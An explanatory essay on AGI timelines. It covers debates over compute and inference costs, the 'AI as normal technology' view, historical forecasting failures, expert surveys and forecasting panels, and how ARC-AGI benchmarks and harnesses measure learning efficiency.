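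Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the cost of AI with the cost of a person doing the same task at each frontier model's 50% horizon, and found that the ratio had not risen from one model to the next. Even when it capped AI spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. If that is right, the trend does not depend on increasingly expensive runs, and extra spending would lengthen horizons further.

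These findings can be reconciled because any one model becomes expensive near the limit of its ability, but its successor does the same task cheaply. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* makes this point in reply to Ord. The research group agrees with much of his analysis, but argues that the price of a given level of ability falls fast and that there is too little data on reinforcement learning to support firm conclusions. Redwood and Epoch have the stronger argument about the cost of running agents, at least for the software tasks that METR measures.

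Ord's point about training is less affected. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he estimated that companies could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computing power as the earlier stage of training, and then tenfold again. He therefore expected progress to slow only a little in 2026 and appreciably from 2027 onwards. METR's November report on Anthropic found that progress had sped up instead, though his forecast for 2027 is still untested. But Ord had also warned that reinforcement learning mainly improves abilities that are easy to score, which would make benchmarks, including METR's index, rise faster than general ability.

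Another reply is that progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that better algorithms multiply the effect of computing power threefold each year, and better hardware 1.4-fold. Together they would produce a tenfold gain every 1.6 years. This is a good answer to predictions of a standstill but a weaker one to Ord, whose formula requires a millionfold gain to halve the error once, which would take almost ten years at that rate. Researchers also need chips to find better algorithms, so the threefold gain might not continue if chips were scarce.

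Electricity demand can be used to estimate roughly when input limits would bind. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year while chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year. Power demand then grows about 2.9-fold a year. If the largest run needs one gigawatt today, its counterpart would need about 23 in three years and 190 in five, when the whole United States uses a little under 500 on average. Companies can keep this growth going for longer by extending training runs or spreading them across several sites, but not for another decade. Input limits therefore give little reason to doubt that AGI could arrive in 2028, but much more reason to doubt steady progress through the 2030s. Someone who takes these limits seriously might hold a forecast like the invented forecast B, in which AGI comes soon or takes a very long time.

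A participant in the discussion with Ord asked whether the value of AI might rise as fast as its cost, as OpenAI argues when it says that revenue from better models pays for the next round of chips. At a constant hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, which would not cover a cost that more than doubled. The participant found the assumption of a constant wage implausibly simple. A machine that can run a whole project may be worth far more than one that does half of it and needs a person for the rest.

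### Ability is not use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call these technologies "normal" because people and institutions determined how fast they transformed societies. They mean the phrase "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation on how to treat it. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species that might become superintelligent, and expect its effects to unfold over decades.

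In a talk of the same name at the World Bank, Narayanan divided the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies build products on it, such as a code editor. Early users then try the products, and finally people adapt their habits and organisations to them. He stressed the large gap between models and products, because a test of a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Electric motors are the classic case of slow adaptation. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else in place. Most of the gain came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

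The "normal technology" view is distinct from the view that AI is disappointing, though readers often confuse the two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) separates it from a "mirage" view, in which AI is overhyped, and from a third view that expects autonomous and possibly superhuman systems. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* criticizes new supporters who adopted the view because GPT-5 had let them down, and questions how good their evidence was if one product could change their view of where AI is heading.

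The argument from slow adoption is a weaker forecast of when AGI will arrive than its reputation suggests, because it mostly concerns what happens after a laboratory has built AGI. Slow adoption would delay AGI itself only if machines have to learn some jobs by practising them in real firms. That may be true of nursing or diplomacy, where mistakes can do serious harm and nobody can simulate the work well, but it is much less true of programming.

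Software is also where adoption has been fastest. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably answer that programmers can test the output at once and need no regulator's permission. But this leads to the strongest reply from the other side, which is that AI companies put new abilities to use with the least delay, and automating AI research would speed up everything else. Anthropic, for example, can use Claude to build a better Claude without waiting for hospitals to reorganise.

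*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) revisits the debate with another year's evidence and acknowledges that it overlaps heavily with an earlier rebuttal by the blogger Scott Alexander. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay is popular mainly because people, including the paper's own author, would like it to be true. That may be so, but a liking for dramatic futures can mislead people just as easily. The speed of research inside AI companies is a better test than anyone's motives. If that speed keeps rising while hospitals and courts change slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about most institutions but wrong about the ones that determine when AGI arrives.

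### Seventy years of failed predictions

AI researchers have been too optimistic since the field began. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, forecast a significant advance by about ten people in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. According to AAAI, over-promising led to several "winters", and many machine learning specialists came to avoid the words "artificial intelligence" when describing their work.

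A simple way to turn this record into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, and with no other information, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

m / (n + m + 1).

If each year since 1956 counts as a failed attempt, n is 70. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 10/81, or about 12%, and the cumulative chance does not reach 50% until 2097. If progress depends on computing power, however, each tenfold increase in the largest training runs might be a better unit than a year. Assuming about 20 such increases since the 1950s and six more in the next decade, the chance of AGI within that decade is 6/27, or about 22%. The two estimates differ by nearly a factor of two, though both rest on the same history, and neither accounts for what machines can now do.

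The base rate is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about current AI, but evidence about current systems should move them a long way from it. The failed predictions are better evidence about forecasters than about machines. They show that experts close to the work can be confident and badly wrong. Simon seems to have gone wrong by inferring, from programs that could prove theorems and play games, that the rest of human work would follow. People who infer AGI from success at software and AI research are making a similar leap, though from a much broader set of abilities.

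They reply that the early pioneers had no measured trend to extrapolate and no product that millions of people paid for. They can also point out that cautious predictions have a poor record too. AAAI remarks that only five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with sentences in plain English. After the AI winters, many academics learned to avoid talking about the future, which protected them from embarrassment but did not make them better at predicting it. Sarma and colleagues note that the field still lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's judgement against, and that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

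## What surveys and forecasting panels predict, and how past forecasts fared

No forecast of AGI has come due yet. But researchers have collected predictions about AI since 2016, and many concerned smaller milestones whose outcomes are now known, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. Most groups of forecasters underestimated progress in 2025 and 2026. Their dates for AGI have mostly moved earlier, but still range from the next few years to the middle of the century.

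### The main surveys and panels

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of surveys, asking AI researchers nearly identical questions four times. It contacts everyone it can reach who has recently published in leading AI venues, and asks when they expect high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, and *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) gave 2059. ChatGPT came out a few months later. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023, moved the date to 2047.

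AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth edition of its survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, it invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents predicted high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 but the automation of every occupation only by 2098. Their answers predate the coding agents that led many forecasters to shorten their timelines in 2026.

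The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of 339 experts every month, including computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

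The condition matters. Without it, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

With an 80% chance that the condition holds, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50/0.80). The experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and interpolating between them puts 62.5% in about 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough because it treats the panel's medians as if one person held them all, but a headline of "AGI by 2050" still overstates the experts' confidence.

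On Metaculus, as 80,000 Hours records, the dates came forward by decades after 2020 and have since slipped by two years.

The most recent survey, and one of the smallest, is the news site Cybernews's October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five. These groups make up 65% of the sample, yet 53% of respondents thought AGI would require a breakthrough, a majority that Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also notes. At least 18% must therefore have thought that AGI would require a breakthrough and also that it would arrive within five years or already existed. The AAAI survey could not identify such respondents because it gave no date.

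| Group | Collected | Who answered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, first survey | 2016 | 352 researchers | HLMI: 50% by 2061 |
| AI authors, second survey | Summer 2022 | 738 researchers | HLMI: 50% by 2059 |
| AI authors, third survey | October 2023 | 2,778 researchers | HLMI: 50% by 2047 |
| AI authors, fourth survey | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | HLMI: 50% by 2042 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Nearly 2,000 forecasts | AGI: 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
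| LEAP experts | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Standing expert panel | AGI, if before 2100: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Forecasters with strong records | AGI, if before 2100: 50% by 2047 |
| Cybernews | 1–9 October 2026 | 103 researchers | AGI: 22% say it exists, 66% say it exists or will within five years |

### From separate answers to one date

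The headline date from an AI Impacts survey depends on how analysts turn the answers into a probability curve. Half the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give a number of years for each. The other half see three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and give a probability for each. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers to estimate the probability that person would assign to HLMI by any year. They then combine the individual curves into one, and the headline date is the year in which it crosses 50%.

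In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers to measure how much each step of the analysis matters, and found that the form of the question matters a great deal. Among people asked for a number of years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among those asked for a probability, the median answer was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. AI Impacts assigns the two forms at random, so this gap of about 20 years comes from the question, not from differences between the respondents.

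The forecast also depends on how the individual curves are combined. AI Impacts averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 0%, 10% and 80%. The average is 30% but the median is 10%. If the same three say 20%, 90% and 100% for 2060, the average is 70% and the median is 90%. The average therefore gives an earlier date for a small chance of HLMI, and a later date for a near-certainty, than the median does. Adamczewski found this pattern in every case he examined, though he had very little confidence that the median was the better choice. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50.

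Fitting a curve to each person's answers made little difference to the combined result, but it distorted some people's views. The type of curve AI Impacts used can match two of a person's answers exactly, but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

Adamczewski also merged the HLMI answers with those about automating every occupation. Together, his changes moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 with the same survey data. He advises against quoting a single year and prefers to give two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Researchers disagreed more than these two points suggest, with the middle half putting the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

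Whether to merge the two questions is debatable, but his results are a good reason not to rely much on the exact year in any edition. Changes between editions are more trustworthy because AI Impacts kept the questions nearly the same. Its respondents seem to expect HLMI much sooner than they did in 2022.

### Who answers, and why

About nine in ten of the researchers invited in December 2024 did not reply. To reduce the risk of a skewed sample, AI Impacts pays people to respond and sends an invitation that mentions the future of AI progress but not its dangers, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023 only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people alarmed about AI did not dominate the survey. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond than others and expected HLMI earlier,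 which suggests that a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

It is harder to correct for people the survey never reaches. AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less, so their staff are probably under-represented, as Portfolio reports.

Each forecasting group has its own bias. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so questions about AGI attract people who are unusually interested in AI. Superforecasters earn the title on questions that resolve within a year or so, and many know little about AI. In 2022, 33 of them gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. A year later Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030 using the same definition. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts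 explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since Samotsvety's members had studied AI much more closely.

Forecasters also have little to lose from a bad forecast about 2050. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Alexander describes "Platt's law", which holds that forecasters always place transformative AI about 30 years ahead. A date that far off is still soon enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster will have retired by then. The AI Impacts surveys do not fit this pattern. The first edition put HLMI 45 years away, and later editions put it 37, 24 and then 18 years away, either because respondents changed their minds or because new respondents held different views.

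Forecasters may have revised their timelines too slowly. Someone who expects to bring a forecast forward next year should do so now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that people are reacting late. In November 2026, thezvi argued that many of the forecasters who shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic were overdue in doing so, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. But not all revisions have shortened timelines. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's forecast for fully automated coding later by three to five years, and the group moved it earlier again the following spring.

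### How the early surveys fared

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander checked them in 2023 and found that the experts' median dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six, which is about the balance good forecasters should achieve. The experts expected AI to write a high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right.

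The 2022 survey's forecasts were far less accurate on the same questions. Nine milestones arrived before the experts' median dates and none arrived after. Some had already happened when the survey went out. For example, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected that in 2027. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT met another five milestones when it appeared three months after the survey, though the experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

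Alexander's explanation is that respondents choose a delay that sounds right for how hard a task seems, whatever the year. A guess of "seven years" made in 2016 is accurate if AI first does the task in 2023, but a similar guess made in 2022 is years too late. The typical milestone date moved three years later between the two surveys. It would have moved six if respondents had kept the same delays, so his explanation seems to be about half true. He also found almost no relation between the order in which the 2022 experts expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

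### Forecasts made since 2025

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of more recent predictions, including Todd's own. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he later joined the LEAP panel. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, in the table below, are sets of difficult problems in mathematics and competitive programming, respectively.

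| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | LEAP medians: 3 to 3.5 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
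| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two sets of problems were too low, and most people's were lower still. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd chose which of his own predictions to review, so the selection may flatter him, but he reports two clear misses, and in both he expected slower progress than occurred. The revenue figures are a useful check on the test scores. A company can train a model to do well on a particular kind of problem, but customers would not have paid $100 billion a year for that alone.

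Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misread percentages. If a score doubles every six months from 2%, it reaches 64% after two and a half years. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and adds two points every six months would expect only 12%.

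The LEAP panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon contain a similar puzzle. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is about 1.2 doublings in eight months. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, which leaves three or four years for the next 1.2 doublings. Medians from separate questions need not be as consistent as one person's answers should be, but such a sharp slowdown needs an explanation. If the horizon doubled every four months, a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours in May would be followed by one with a horizon of eight hours before the end of 2026.

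Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the superforecasters, who had started with lower estimates of AI's impact by 2040, raised them about twice as much as the experts did over nine months.

### Open mathematical problems

The largest forecasting error so far may be in mathematics. In the survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved one of these in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By October, OpenAI had also claimed results on hundreds of other open problems. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a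 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

Mathematicians have not finished checking these results. Todd says confirming the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years. The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer check rules out most errors, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. If either result is correct, the survey's median forecast was 28 years too late.

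Other forecasts were closer but still far off. The LEAP experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with a new idea. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

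### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Company leaders have been the main exception to this pessimism. Todd suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. Dario Amodei's prediction at Davos about software engineering fits that pattern so far. The early end of his six-to-twelve-month range has passed, and OpenAI's agents, working alone, still fail at most of the longer research tasks.

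Todd's correction works for deadlines a few months away, but is much less useful for AGI. If the leaders' "two to five years" can also stretch threefold, the range becomes two to fifteen years, which covers most of the disputed dates.

The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, though the gap is smaller than its title suggests. Todd puts actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, but its revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains that the title refers to the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, although his median had already moved to 2028.

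Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### From benchmarks to the date of AGI

The people who best predicted recent benchmark results generally expect AGI earlier than those who predicted them worst. This is some evidence for the earlier dates, because a person who expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 probably misjudged how fast the field was moving, and the same mistake would have shaped their date for AGI.

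But the recent successes are not independent, because anyone who assumed in early 2025 that the faster trend would continue would have done well on mathematics, programming and time horizons. Suppose an optimist's view made each result four times as likely as a sceptic's did. If the three results were independent, someone who began with equal trust in both should now favour the optimist by 4³, or 64 to 1. If all three followed from one correct guess about the trend, the odds are only 4 to 1. The true odds are probably much closer to 4 to 1. The forecasts also covered only 18 months, so they are weak evidence of who can predict the 2030s. A plan that depends on AGI arriving after 2040 looks riskier than it did two years ago, but the record doesn't show whether 2028 or 2035 is more likely.

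A different difficulty applies to definitions such as HLMI, which require machines to do every task. The date of HLMI is the date of the last task to fall:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ),

where each T is the year in which machines master one task. A forecaster can be years too late on almost every task and still be too early on HLMI, if one stubborn task takes longer than expected. The 2016 experts thought that a machine would fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, two years before AI could write a history essay. The essays came on time, but in 2023 no machine could yet fold laundry that well. The recent surprises were in mathematics and software, so they are better evidence about AGI defined by office work, as in the LEAP survey, than about HLMI or the Metaculus question, which both include physical skills.

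## Whether today's systems can learn and transfer across domains

The learning-based definition of AGI requires a system to pick up skills that nobody trained it for. The recent surprises in mathematics and software are weak evidence about whether a system can do this. Researchers have tried to measure the ability directly, and the best model they have tested now learns unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical human player. There is much less evidence that AI systems keep what they learn or use it in another domain.

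### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers were measuring what a system can do now when they should have been measuring how well it learns. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can get a system to almost any test score. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its programmers may have built in their own knowledge of the game.

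Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, his measure is roughly

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Skill is how well the system does the task after learning. Priors are the part of the solution it had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the test departs from what was enough to succeed in training. In Chollet's example, a system sees two labelled numbers, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true", but a system that remembered both examples and used the label of the nearer one would succeed. The full measure is an average over many tasks, weighted by importance.

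Suppose two systems learn the same unfamiliar strategy game and both end up scoring 80%. System A practised for 10 hours and system B for 10,000. A performance-based test would rate them equal. To apply Chollet's measure, assume that both start with priors of 0.2, that the generalization difficulty is 0.5, and that every 10 hours of practice adds 0.2 to experience. Then

A: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.0

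B: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 200) ≈ 0.002.

A is about 500 times as efficient. But suppose A learned quickly only because its engineers had built in nearly the whole solution. Its priors might then be 0.98, its experience 0.02, and its generalization difficulty only 0.01, because so little remained to work out. Its result would fall to 0.008. Testers therefore need to establish what was built into a system or learned earlier before they credit it with fast learning, which is hard for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

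Hours are only a rough substitute here, because Chollet counts information and ignores repetition that teaches a learner nothing new. Nobody can calculate the exact quantities, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that would solve the task, and no general procedure can find that length. The formula is useful mainly as a guide to designing tests.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only true one.

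### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker must apply that rule to a new grid. The rules rely only on what psychologists think people know from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. The tasks contain no words or cultural symbols, and each has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. People need about 30 seconds per task. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

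According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI scores on the test stayed below 20% until 2024, even though language models grew enormously. Scores rose when companies built models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether o3 had shown intelligence or the test had failed to measure it. A year after o3's result, GPT-5.2 Pro became the first model to pass 90%, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

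ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each task, so people needed about five minutes to solve one. GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% on it, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%.

Some of this progress may have come from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports evidence of this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers, with instructions that did not mention colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code of the public ARC tasks. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the results. In Chollet's terms, such training adds to a system's priors, so a high score is less impressive. The colour references are good evidence that Gemini had encountered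 ARC tasks, but they don't show how much this raised its score.

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and no stated goal. It must explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The private games differ deliberately from the public ones, to make practice less useful. Each level has a score based on the number of moves,

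level score = (human moves / AI moves)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A system that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

| Test | What the test taker must do | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer one rule from a few examples | Below 20% until 2024 | 87.5% (o3), 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
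| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Infer several rules that work together | 17.6% (GPT-5.1) | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn a game without instructions | 0.5% or less at launch | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

A typical person would not necessarily score 100%, although the foundation says that humans can solve all the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test if at least two of them finished every level. The human move count for a level comes only from the players who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the foundation's selection rule makes the estimate plausible.

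### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

To play a game, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it each new screen and passes on its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's scores with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and required Astra to decide what to write down and carry forward as notes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations.

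OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 screens at one character for each of a screen's 4,096 cells. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

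According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol, which is unfair because Sol had used the standard harness. But the headline gives the harness too much credit. The Provider Adapter is a general product feature rather than a guide to the games. It preserves the model's own earlier work and the record of play. The ability to figure out an unfamiliar game therefore lies mostly in Astra. The gap between the two scores shows how much Astra depends on easy access to its earlier observations and reasoning.

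A harness can also supply the ability being tested. The foundation describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built while working with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers' strategies evidently suited the first game but not the second, so they deserve much of the credit for the high score.

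It is less clear which of the adapter's two features helped Astra. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. If "none" means that Astra did little or no hidden reasoning, the adapter had little to preserve, and most of the gain probably came from better access to the record of the game.

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many moves per level on average. The foundation had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need far more exploration than a person, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet measures learning efficiency in terms of information, not money, so the expense doesn't make Astra a less efficient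 learner in his sense.

ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games are a small sample of such skills. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. A new job rarely has any of these properties. The foundation also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

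Critics can reply that the foundation has released a harder test each time AI caught up with the last one. The foundation says openly that it plans to do this, and the definition has not changed with the tests. But a definition is of little use for forecasting if no result would ever satisfy it. The foundation could answer these critics better if it announced in advance what evidence would be enough.

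A more serious doubt is that outsiders don't know how many similar games Astra was trained on. The private games make it unlikely that Astra had memorised solutions, but the foundation warned before launch that a developer could train a model on large numbers of lookalikes. If OpenAI did so, part of the 99.9% reflects that training.

### A score for ten mental abilities

Another way to look for missing abilities is to list what human minds can do and test a machine on each item. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten broad abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% would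 mean AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

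The zeros for long-term storage are the most relevant to learning. The tests include recalling the plot of a film that the user showed the system last weekend, or applying an accounting format agreed earlier in the week. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, a test worth only one point, in which the test taker must work out a rule for sorting cards from being told "right" or "wrong". Together, these are the 11 points closest to the learning-based definition of AGI, and a system could miss all of them and still score 89%.

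Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile and not just the total, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. They weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. If long-term storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 44%.

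*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism. Psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, but the test's designers still choose the weights, the conditions for the memory tests and how to combine the results. The theory therefore supports the total score less than it seems to.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to using an arithmetic average of the scores, because it lets strength in mathematics make up for having no memory. His alternative combines several kinds of average, most of which penalise uneven profiles. It lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, its total in an earlier version of the scores, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

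The objection is sound, but the new figure depends heavily on how Fourati handles scores of zero. One of his averages is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With the scores in the table, replacing GPT-5's zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while replacing it with a hundredth gives about 39%. The ten separate scores are more informative than any of these totals.

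The figures are also old. The project page from Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model from August 2025. Astra's success at discovering hidden rules suggests that a newer model would do better, at least on adaptation. That model's score for long-term storage would depend partly on whether the testers let it keep notes.

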